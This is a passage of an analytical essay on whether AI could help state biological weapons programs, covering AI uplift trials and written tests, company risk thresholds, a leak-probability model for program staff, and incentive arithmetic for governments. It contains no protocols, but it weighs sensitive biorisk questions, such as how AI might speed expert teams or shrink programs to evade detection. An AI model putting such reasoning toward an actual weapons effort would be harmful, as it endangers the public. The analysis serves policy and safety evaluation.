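Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that past programs lacked skill more than materials, so AI would matter most to a new program if it could supply skill. Researchers have tested AI models with written questions and planning exercises, and watched people use them in a laboratory. The models do very well on the written questions, but in the laboratory they have given beginners a modest advantage at most. A government would hire trained scientists, though, and researchers know much less about how far AI would speed up those scientists' work.

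### Tests on paper

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions describe problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses, and the person or model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. Götting and colleagues (2025) designed the test and used it to compare AI models with expert virologists, who answered only questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 percent of the questions correctly and outscored 94 percent of the experts, who averaged about 22 percent.

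Later models do better. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that Claude went from below expert level on this test to comfortably above it within a year.

Troubleshooting is close to what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley means by tacit knowledge, because often only an experienced colleague can tell why an experiment failed. But a written test can cover only the experience that somebody has put into words. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results, describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Those results cover only the 107 questions without images. The other 172 require the model to look at a picture, which is closer to what a scientist does at the bench.

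Anthropic has also tested a longer task, in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefense experts graded the plans. In the trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, the average score with Claude Opus 4 was 2.53 times the average with the internet alone. Plans written with Claude also contained far fewer errors at key steps. A similar experiment in 2023, with older models, found no significant difference.

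The figure of 2.53 compares marks for written plans, so it does not mean that someone with Claude would be 2.53 times as likely to make a weapon. Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies", since a real attempt would also depend on tacit knowledge, materials and persistence.

Stronger models have reduced the errors further without eliminating them. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of a model from April 2026, reports a trial in which people wrote a laboratory plan for virology work. Their plans contained an average of 11.6 critical failures when they used the internet alone, 6.5 when they used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and 4.3 when they used Mythos Preview. A plan with four serious errors might still fail unless its author had the experience to find and correct them.

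### Beginners in a laboratory

Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic tasks, and found no sign that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including the participants who had only the internet, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial that followed in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks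 that together modelled part of the work of producing a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Their only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, four hours on how to use AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant.

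Before the trial, a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the beginners would succeed with AI and 12 percent without it. The panel overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much the models would help. Because so few people succeeded, the trial was much less sensitive than Hong and colleagues had planned. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

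The researchers also combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit and even some harm, but it makes a very large benefit for beginners unlikely. The AI users tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

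One task tested tacit knowledge well because participants had to keep living cells healthy and judge their condition by eye. About 69 percent of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 percent, a significant difference. The result for the group without AI may be more important, because more than half of these beginners learned the task from the internet and practice, although the researchers had expected it to be hard for anyone without a mentor.

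The trial provides weaker evidence about a complete project, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one continuous process. The models are also well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

### Why good answers did not become good experiments

Even when a model can produce the answer to a beginner's problem, the beginner may be unable to get it from the model or use it. Experts write the questions in tests like the virology one, using precise technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. In one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI users submitted their first orders sooner than the other group but were no more likely to order the right materials.

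Heavy users of the models also did no better than light users in the one task with enough successes to compare them. Forty percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Better training might have changed this, but some skills may be easier to learn by watching, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to think the models helped them less, while the group without AI grew more confident that it would have helped.

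Under either explanation, the poor results of beginners are weak evidence that AI would be of little use to experts in a state program. If beginners failed mainly because they could not judge the models' answers, trained scientists should gain more from AI than beginners did. If beginners lacked manual skill that words cannot convey, trained scientists already have much of it, and AI would neither supply it nor need to.

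Testing is difficult even with the right participants. Experts at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable pointed out that biological data are uncertain and that results vary with location and environment. They also thought testing was falling behind the models. An eight-week trial takes months to plan and analyse, by which time companies have usually released better models.

### Is the barrier overstated?

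Some researchers think that tacit knowledge was never as important as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley claims. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that AI safety assessments rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may therefore create a false sense of security. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb, and they discuss past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. From these examples they list what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can put these elements into words.

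They then questioned three models from 2024 about a test case involving a virus and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. The Belfer Center similarly expects language models to replace some knowledge that people used to acquire over decades.

The bomb is good evidence that a determined person can do difficult practical work without a teacher. It is weaker evidence about biology, because living organisms vary and die in ways that chemicals do not. The conversations with the models show that people who knew the subject judged the instructions accurate, but not that someone else could have followed them. About 95 percent of the beginners in the laboratory trial did not complete the core tasks, although they had newer models than these.

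Brent and McKelvey could reply that the trial lasted only eight weeks, with four hours of work a day, and that the participants had no strong reason to succeed. They could also point out that nine people with almost no experience completed the core tasks without a teacher, five of them without AI. None of them should have succeeded if tacit knowledge were an absolute barrier.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel respond to such claims by arguing that new tools demand new skills. Someone who uses AI no longer needs to remember every detail of a method, but has to know what the model is good at, what to ask it and when to doubt it. The mistaken orders for materials in the laboratory trial fit this argument. But the new skills may take much less time to learn than the old ones. If a model and a few months of practice could replace even part of the five years that staff at the Soviet institute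 Vector needed, a program would benefit, although it would still need skilled people.

Neither side's evidence covers the organisational problems that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in past programs, such as the isolation of Soviet laboratories from one another. Isolated scientists could consult a model as they would an expert, but it would not have other laboratories' secret results unless the program gave it every laboratory's files. Security officers would probably resist that, since a single leak could then reveal the whole program. AI also wouldn't stop frightened scientists from inventing results, and a model given invented results would give bad advice.

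### What AI does for trained scientists

Brent and McKelvey also complain that the usual tests overlook how much AI can help people who are already skilled. Anthropic has begun to study such people. *Section 2*, online notes on its evaluation of Mythos Preview, reports that more than a dozen experts tried the model and gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4. They found that it saved meaningful time but did not consistently offer new insights.

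Anthropic later gave teams of experts a research exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. One scenario involved viruses that infect bacteria and the other involved rare-earth metals, both presumably harmless substitutes for weapons work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's safety documentation, quotes the main results. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

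These are only estimates of time saved, because they do not compare the teams with similar teams working without AI. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the error might now be smaller, but the trial is still a good reason to use a comparison group.

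The reports from these exercises have also scored poorly for feasibility, never more than 3 out of 10. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Avoiding these errors depends largely on scientific judgement, the part of experience that takes longest to acquire. An expert team might have enough judgement to discard the bad ideas, and would then keep most of the time saved.

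Saving time on reading, planning and analysis speeds up a program only to the extent that those activities take up its time. If they account for a share *f* of the work, and AI makes them *s* times as fast, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

This formula is Amdahl's law, from computer science. If the teams used their full 16 hours, or two working days, the graders' estimate of 15 days implies that *s* is 7.5. The table shows the effect of that value for different shares of desk work. The shares are illustrative because no published figure exists for a real weapons program.

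| Share of the work done at a desk | Overall speed if desk work is 7.5 times as fast | Overall speed if desk work takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 40% | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 60% | 2.1 times | 2.5 times |

American weapons scientists recalled needing two decades to understand their agents. At 1.5 times the speed, that would still take more than 13 years, though a new team would start with far better science than they had. The formula also assumes that the laboratory work stays the same. If AI helped scientists choose better experiments, they would need fewer, which could save much more time. Whether AI can do this is probably the most important unknown about AI and state programs. A trial in which trained teams did real laboratory work, with and without AI, could begin to answer it.

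Such a trial should include trained scientists who are new to the specialty. A scientist like the cancer specialist in Iraq's program can handle equipment and notice an implausible answer, but lacks specialist knowledge, which models have plenty of. This group may well gain more from AI than beginners or established experts.

Some evidence also comes from how scientists in other countries already use the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of researchers whose work could have both medical and hostile uses. Several had links to state institutions or state funding. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withholds their names and countries. Claude's help ranged from organising documents to contributing to the research itself. One user drafted an entire grant application with Claude in about an hour, including the hypothesis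 and experimental design. In another case, which involved older and weaker models, Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical.

Anthropic also reviewed a month of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. This shows that capable scientists at such institutions find the models useful. It is not evidence of a weapons program, and Anthropic does not claim it is.

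### What the companies' thresholds cover

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. For a time, one of Anthropic's thresholds referred to states. The company added it in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop biological and other weapons of mass destruction, according to the changelog for its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026).

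Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons that May. Anthropic now uses two levels, which it describes in its report on the model Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it can give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace "rare expert talent", which the company considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy made a similar distinction. Its lower level concerned help to novices with known threats, and its higher level included enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

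Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it became less sure of this during 2026. In its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic called the judgement on CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models and said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model still had several weaknesses that limited its ability to replace scarce experts. In November, the company concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

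Mowshowitz agrees with the November decision but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have changed it. He also doubts that this kind of test would warn of a sudden improvement in advance. The scores have risen steadily with each model, and without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell how close the latest model came to it.

The wording of the threshold matters more for states. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definition considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways it could contribute to a new weapon. A government that already employs such experts does not need to replace them, but it would benefit from a model that made them twice as fast, and the 2025 wording would have covered that more clearly. For example, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but could still significantly help a well-resourced group.

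CB-2's reference to new weapons is also restrictive, because most past programs worked with known agents. An expert team that used AI to make a known weapon more quickly would fit neither definition well, because CB-1 describes people with only a basic background and CB-2 describes new weapons. The safeguards that Anthropic adopted because of CB-1 might still block such a team's requests. But a model judged to be below CB-2 could be useful to a state.

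The current definition has some merit. The governments that struggled most, such as Iraq's, lacked the right experts, and a model that could replace them would remove the obstacle that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers most important. Replacing them would also be a much larger change than speeding up a literature review. The definition therefore fits a government that lacks experts better than one that has them.

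### Where specialised tools may matter more

Language models mainly provide knowledge that some expert already has, while biological AI tools can provide something no expert has, such as a design for a new protein. The biological tools are therefore likely to matter more to a skilled team that wants to do something new. In a government's calculation, language models would mostly raise *p*, the chance of success, or lower *C*, the cost. Biological tools might also raise *B*, the value of the weapon, by making it better suited to its purpose.

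*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety, describes a peaceful use of these tools. In 2025 researchers built a model that produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which suggested a possible route to new treatments. In two of the five cases that Anthropic described, scientists used computational design on toxins, largely for medical purposes. The same methods could serve a hostile purpose, and Anthropic could not reliably tell from the work itself which purpose a user had in mind.

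A design from a biological AI tool is only a prediction, and it is likely to be least reliable where the tool had little data to learn from. Medical research has produced a great deal of data on how proteins fold and bind. There is presumably much less public data on how an organism or toxin would behave as a weapon, because few governments have done such experiments and those that did kept most of the results secret. A program would have to collect its own data, which takes staff, facilities and time, although laboratory automation might reduce the need for staff.

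A team would also still need physical tests after the design stage to find out whether the material behaves as the model predicted, whether the team can produce it consistently, and whether the finished weapon works. A better-designed agent would not necessarily have fixed Iraq's ineffective bombs.

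## Could AI shrink a program's workforce, and would that make it harder to find?

AI could affect a government's decision even if it didn't improve the weapon, by letting a smaller team do the same work. The argument is that if AI systems and laboratory robots take over tasks that used to require staff, fewer people learn the secret. Fewer people could then defect, talk or refuse to take part, which would lower *q*, the chance of exposure.

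Some experts partly agree with this argument. *Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) draws on a year of surveys and interviews with specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The specialists thought that technically advanced states would gain the most from AI, and that AI, especially when combined with robotics, might lower those states' risk of detection. But these are opinions on a subject with few historical cases, and the argument could fail at any of its steps.

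### What civilian laboratories now do with few people

In a civilian project, OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to an automated laboratory belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to improve a method of making proteins outside living cells. The method has uses in drug development and diagnostics, according to the technology news site The Decoder. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, the laboratory's machines ran them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. The laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures and produced nearly 150,000 data points. The trade publication SynBioBeta reports that people mainly prepared reagents, loaded the machines and monitored the system.

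This is good evidence that a model and a set of robots can replace much of the routine labour in one kind of experiment. Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, would probably plan the experiments better. But the task suited automation unusually well, because the machines repeated one small, standard reaction thousands of times and nobody had to keep living cells healthy. A weapons program involves many different tasks, and a robot that does one of them well may be useless for the next.

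Cross and Carus quote researchers at the University of Cambridge who call the move from digital design to the physical world "a significant pinch point". The specialists whom Bajema and Zarka consulted similarly expected AI to help most with early research and much less with turning an agent into a weapon. This is partly because weaponization work has few civilian uses and so has produced little data for a model to learn from. They judged that AI reduces the need for skilled people but does not remove it.

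AI also creates jobs, because someone has to collect the data, adapt the models and recognise their mistakes. Bajema and Zarka note that these skills are different from a biologist's, and that institutions rarely have both in the same team. A program that replaced ten technicians with AI might have to hire several AI engineers, who would also learn at least part of the secret.

Even a large saving in labour might not shrink a program's staff. OpenAI writes that automated laboratories can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens, and that the cost of reagents then becomes the limit. A program with such equipment could keep all its scientists and run far more experiments. It would then buy more supplies, and purchases were what exposed Iraq's program. The people in charge may also not want a smaller staff, since a laboratory director who pressed for a program to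 gain budget and influence has little reason to give up either.

The savings would also depend on the program's purpose. Laboratory automation would not remove the visible signs of a large military program, such as dedicated units and training exercises. A security service that wanted a poison for assassinations would need neither, but its program would probably already be small.

### A simple formula for leaks

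Suppose a program does become smaller. A simple formula shows how much safer from leaks it might be. Let *r* now stand for the chance that any one person exposes the program in a given year, rather than the yearly risk to the program as a whole. If *n* people work on it for *t* years, and every person and every year is independent, then

*q* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿᵗ

The term 1 − *r* is the chance that one person keeps the secret for one year. The program stays secret only if that happens all *nt* times.

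The table gives the chance of at least one leak in ten years. The 0.1 percent rate is invented. The other two rates are the highest and lowest estimates in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), a study of how long large groups can keep secrets.

| People in the program | *r* = 0.1% (invented) | *r* = 0.0245% (Grimes, highest) | *r* = 0.0004% (Grimes, lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
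| 1,000 | almost 100% | 91% | 4% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 18% | 5% | 0.1% |

At the invented rate, cutting the staff from 100 to 20 lowers the chance of a leak by 45 percentage points. At Grimes's lowest rate, it lowers the chance by less than one point, because even 100 people would almost certainly keep the secret. So the workforce argument depends heavily on *r*, which nobody has measured for weapons programs.

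Grimes derived the rates from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users; the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. For each one, Grimes took the number of people involved and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then. The surveillance and FBI cases both took six years to be exposed, but the surveillance case involved 30,000 people and gave the lowest rate, while the FBI case involved 500 and gave the highest.

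Two errors in these estimates work in opposite directions. Grimes counted whole workforces, including many people who knew nothing of the secret, which makes people seem more discreet than they were. But all three secrets came out, and leaving out secrets that were kept makes people seem less discreet. Grimes thinks the true leak rate is usually higher than the lowest estimate. That may be right for the United States, where an employee can go to a newspaper or to Congress, but it is doubtful for a police state.

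### Why the formula misleads

The Soviet program is a useful test of the formula, which predicts that it should have leaked. If the program had kept its peak staff of about 65,000 for the 14 years between the BWC's entry into force and Vladimir Pasechnik's defection, the invented rate would imply about 900 leaks. Even at Grimes's lowest rate, the chance of at least one leak would be more than 97 percent, or about 84 percent if the average staff was half as large. Yet Pasechnik was the first senior insider to give Western governments a clear account of the program.

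One likely reason is that the layers of secrecy Smithson describes left most staff with little to reveal, so far fewer people could have exposed the program than worked in it. This also weakens the argument that small teams are harder to find. In a team of 20, most members would probably have to know what they were working on. A program of 100 in which only 20 people understood the purpose would have about as many potential informants.

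The other problem is that leaks are not independent. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, calls the underlying model "memoryless", meaning it assumes that past events do not change the risk of a leak.

In reality, one person's decision to talk affects another's. Zilinskas, a biological weapons specialist, recounts that other Soviet scientists followed Pasechnik to the West and that some who stayed in Russia also began to talk. This happened as the Soviet system weakened and then collapsed, which changed the risks for everyone at once.

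The number of people matters less when the same political conditions affect whether all of them stay silent. In the example, suppose instead that a government's control over its staff is equally likely to be so tight that nobody ever talks, or loose enough that *r* is 0.2 percent. The average *r* is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of a leak in ten years is now 50 percent for 1,000 people, 43 percent for 100 and 16 percent for 20. The gap between the largest and smallest programs shrinks from 82 percentage points to about 34.

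Exposure can also be partial, which the formula doesn't account for. Zilinskas points out that the insiders' testimony covered only the supposedly civilian part of the Soviet program, while the part under the Ministry of Defense, which he considered more important, stayed secret. And a program can be exposed without insiders talking. With a smaller staff, the accident at Sverdlovsk would still have killed people downwind, and Iraq's suppliers would still have had records of its orders.

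Most programs were already small and hard to detect before AI existed, which is perhaps the strongest reason to doubt that AI would make much difference. For a program with fewer than 100 staff, AI might only slightly reduce an already low chance of exposure. The effect would be greater if AI allowed a small team to do what once took thousands of people. No published evidence shows that it can, and the stages that needed the most people, such as large-scale production, are among those where AI's help is least certain.

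### Fewer people to object

People who leak a secret often object to it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers and finds that at least 87 percent acted for apparently moral reasons, often alongside other motives. Employers or others retaliated against more than half of them. A sample of people who spoke out can't show how many colleagues shared their doubts but kept quiet. It does suggest that a program with fewer staff would lose potential objectors as well as potential informants.

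A related worry concerns AI-controlled weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI systems can still leave room for people to disobey. The best-known example of such judgement is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly treated a warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm. A technician in a secret laboratory has less dramatic choices, but can still resign, work slowly or tell a superior that the project is wrong.

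The Soviet record gives little reason to think that such objections stop programs. Smithson describes a scientist who vomited within minutes of learning what the work was for. Many others objected on moral grounds but believed they could not leave without extreme consequences. They had no free press or independent parliament to turn to, and the program kept growing. Replacing scientists with AI would remove an already weak restraint in a country that can silence them this thoroughly, but a stronger one in a country where they can refuse and find other work.

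Each refusal could also disrupt a smaller team more. The Soviet program could replace one unwilling microbiologist among thousands. A team of 20 might have only one person with a particular skill, and that person's departure could stop the work for months unless AI could supply the skill too.

### New records and new witnesses

A government that uses outside help to save on staff exposes its work to outsiders. The experiments in the OpenAI project needed little labour, but they took place in another company's laboratory, where that company's employees prepared the materials and oversaw the machines. A government that hired such a laboratory would have fewer employees of its own, but the laboratory's staff, whom it had not chosen, would witness the work. If it bought the machines instead, it would still depend on suppliers, who keep sales records.

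Commercial AI services can also leave records that no earlier program produced. For example, Anthropic's review of research linked to adversarial state institutions shows that a company can sometimes connect users to a government, though it cannot reliably tell their purpose. Such records would probably be more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one, and their value would depend on how long the company kept them and whether investigators could access them.

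These records and the companies' safeguards matter less for states that do not need the companies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help *novices* make biological weapons. Most of the industry's measures against such risks are voluntary. A company can refuse a request or close an account, which may stop a novice who has no other source of help. It has much less control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, and none over a model a government has trained for itself.

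Bajema and Zarka think advanced states are best placed to build such models because they have the computing power and specialists, and may also have classified data. Building one is a substantial project, partly because data on weapons work is scarce. A less capable state would be more likely to rely on public models and commercial tools, so company safeguards could hinder it. Those safeguards would hinder the states with the most expertise least.

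### The nuclear comparison

Allison and Herzog (2025) make a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They describe a race between technologies that help states build nuclear weapons unnoticed and technologies that help others detect them. They warn that AI may soon replace some of the skilled people a nuclear program needs, and that advanced manufacturing could shrink the program's physical footprint. They also expect AI to improve continuously, driven by commercial demand, and detection to improve in bursts, since governments have tended to improve it after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991.

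Allison and Herzog model this by subtracting a score for detection from a score for concealment. Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20. If progress in AI levels off, the model gives a 16 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt to build nuclear weapons within ten years. If AI's abilities double every seven months and states take advantage of weak detection, the chance is 76 percent. The model shows how much the pace of AI progress could matter, but Allison and Herzog stress that its results are not forecasts. The scores and many of the other inputs are assumptions.

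AI can't remove a nuclear program's need for enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either usually takes large facilities, so inspectors would still have something to look for even if the program employed fewer scientists. Biological programs have no equivalent material, so detecting them depends more on human sources, and losing those sources would matter more. But inspectors and intelligence services are already much worse at detecting biological programs. Small ones have mostly escaped detection without AI's help, while the nuclear detection system that AI threatens has worked fairly well.

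## Would easier development make more governments want these weapons?

If AI made biological weapons programs cheaper, quicker and harder to find, some governments that have no interest in one today might reconsider. Lower costs and better odds of success might make a program seem worthwhile. Governments might also hope that AI would make a weapon's effects easier to control, or that it would improve small attacks they could deny. Others might fear that a rival was using AI to hide its own program. The evidence is much stronger for some of these possibilities than for others.

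### Cheaper programs with better odds

Warnings that technology will spread biological weapons mostly concern how hard the weapons are to make. Yassif, Korol and Kane argue in the NTI essay collection that progress in biotechnology is making sophisticated weapons easier for a wider range of actors to engineer. In another essay in the collection, Alex John London describes the worry that AI could let "rogue states", among others, develop such weapons more easily, quickly or cheaply. London's own concern is that people discussing AI use terms like "emergent abilities" too loosely.

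Making a program easier does not necessarily make it more attractive. The inequality from the opening section, *pB* − *C* − *qL* > *A*, shows when it would. In the table below, *A*, the value of the best alternative, is zero, and the other numbers are invented. In this example, AI raises the chance of success (*p*) from 0.2 to 0.4, cuts the cost (*C*) from 15 to 10, and lowers the chance of exposure (*q*) from 0.4 to 0.3, while the loss from exposure (*L*) stays at 50.

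| Value of the weapon (*B*) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 × 100 − 15 − 0.4 × 50 = −15 | 0.4 × 100 − 10 − 0.3 × 50 = +15 |
| 10 | 0.2 × 10 − 15 − 0.4 × 50 = −33 | 0.4 × 10 − 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −21 |

A government that values the weapon at 100 would reject the program without AI and start it with AI. A government that values the weapon at 10 would reject the program with or without AI, even if AI made success certain.

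Most of the difference comes from *p*. Doubling the chance of success adds 20 points if the weapon is worth 100, but only 2 if it is worth 10. The savings on cost and exposure add 10 points in either case, which alone would not be enough to change the first government's mind.

With these numbers, a program breaks even if the weapon is worth 175 without AI, or 62.5 with it. AI changes the decision only for governments that value the weapon between those figures. Governments that value it more would have started a program anyway, and those that value it less still have no reason to. So the dispute over whether AI will increase demand is largely about how useful governments think these weapons are.

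The example probably overstates AI's effect. No trial has measured how much AI helps trained scientists with real laboratory work, so nobody knows whether it could double *p*. Most programs were also already small and hard to find, so *q* has less room to fall.

AI could also improve the alternatives, which the example ignores by setting *A* to zero. The weapons specialists Bajema and Zarka surveyed thought AI would help soonest with disinformation and planning operations. False reports of an outbreak can cause panic, and Bajema and Zarka write that such campaigns are becoming as strategically important as actual weapons. If AI made a disinformation campaign or a cyberattack worth 20 to the first government, that government would choose it over a biological program worth 15.

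### Could AI make the weapons more useful?

*AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how AI might raise *B*. It argues that states are unlikely to carry out large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. In theory, AI could help advanced teams make the effects more precise, such as by limiting them to one region or to people with certain genes. A state could then damage a rival's food supply or cause a health crisis there with less risk to its own population. CNAS calls these capabilities speculative and doubts that scientists can solve all the technical problems, but thinks success would "dramatically alter states' incentives".

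Cross and Carus, like CNAS, think governments avoid biological weapons mainly because the weapons aren't very useful. Their theory implies that there would be more programs if AI made the weapons precise and predictable. They differ from CNAS mainly in how seriously they take that possibility.

There is some reason to doubt that easier development would make more governments want these weapons. Most of the specialists in Bajema and Zarka's survey thought that targeting an ethnic group was scientifically problematic, because genetic markers unique to one group are rare. Limiting a contagious disease to one region would mean controlling how people travel and meet, which no change to the organism can do. A government would also have to trust a model's prediction of how the weapon would behave, and might discover that the prediction was wrong only after the disease had reached its own people.

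CNAS also warns that the same techniques could produce viruses that spread more easily and kill more people. That would make an accident or a reckless attack far worse, but it would not necessarily make more governments want the weapon. Curran and Eyal's argument about pandemic pathogens implies that a government would value such a virus less than a milder one if it expected the disease to spread back to its own country.

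In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Lewis (2026) sees no change in *B*. He describes biological weapons as "easy to create, but hard to use", because they are unpredictable, difficult to deliver and liable to infect the attacker. In his view, AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design but doesn't change the practical difficulties or the reasons not to use them.

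Lewis supports this with a poor account of the history. He writes that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car, which leaves out Japan's attacks on China. The subway attack is presumably the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack in Tokyo, which used sarin, a chemical weapon. The record of failed programs also contradicts his claim that the weapons are easy to make. But his main point could still be right, since large-scale use has been extremely rare even with Japan included.

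A more serious problem is that Lewis treats design and use as separate. A weapon's design partly determines how predictable it is, so a better design could remove some of the difficulties he lists. Neither CNAS nor Lewis shows whether AI can do this. His reasons also don't all apply to every weapon. For example, a toxin can't spread from its victim back to the attacker, so the risk of infection gives a security service no reason to avoid one.

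### Small attacks that a government can deny

Cross and Carus accept that governments may find biological weapons useful for assassinations and other small operations, and expect such operations to be combined with cyberattacks and disinformation. Bajema and Zarka describe the same shift away from Cold War plans for battlefield use, and suggest that authoritarian governments might see AI as a tool for repression at home.

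AI might still change few decisions here, because a small program can be worth starting without it. Suppose a security service values a poison for assassinations at only 10, but its program costs 1 and has a 60 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of exposure. If *L* is still 50, the result is

0.6 × 10 − 1 − 0.05 × 50 = 2.5

If AI raised the chance of success to 80 percent, the program would be worth 4.5 instead of 2.5. The service would start the program in both cases unless it had a better alternative, so AI would change its choice only if another method, such as a gun or a chemical poison, was worth between 2.5 and 4.5.

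Cross and Carus point out that Russia's use of poisons has not led other countries to adopt biological weapons. This suggests that most governments either don't want to kill people this way or have other means of killing them. Governments that do want to may not fear exposure much. If the Kremlin had Alexei Navalny poisoned, the expulsion of Russian diplomats after the Salisbury attack did not deter it.

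AI might increase demand most for weapons that attack crops and livestock. Cross and Carus, like CNAS, mention such attacks as something a state might want to carry out. They would hurt a rival's economy without directly endangering the attacker's people, and blame would be hard to prove because farms also have natural outbreaks. But plant and animal diseases cross borders, so an attacker would still have to worry about its own farms and those of its allies.

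### Did earlier advances create new programs?

Cross and Carus dismiss the argument that easier development would make more governments want these weapons as technological determinism. They quote Kathleen Vogel, who writes that such thinking often treats technological developments, "once set in motion", as unstoppable. They also quote James Revill and John Borrie, who point out that a militarily useful program still needs funding, contracts, facilities, experience and a sophisticated organisation.

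Cross and Carus conclude that "capabilities are not being translated into intent". Their main evidence is that the number of programs has fallen since the late 1970s, even though biology has advanced enormously and the relevant technology and expertise have spread to many more countries.

The failure of earlier predictions is another reason to doubt that easier development would make more governments want these weapons. Americans have warned since 1945 that cheap biological weapons would spread, but few countries ever developed them. Anyone who makes the same prediction about AI needs to explain why it would be right this time.

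However, the falling number of programs is weaker evidence than it looks. After the 1970s, the BWC gained members, the Soviet Union collapsed, and several of the governments that ran programs lost power. These changes could have reduced the number of programs even if better technology made the weapons more attractive. Small covert programs are also so hard to detect that a rise in them might not show up in the count.

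The count also leaves out the growth of existing programs, such as the Soviet expansion in the 1970s. Politics played a large part in that expansion, as Cross and Carus would expect, but so did a belief about what genetic engineering would make possible.

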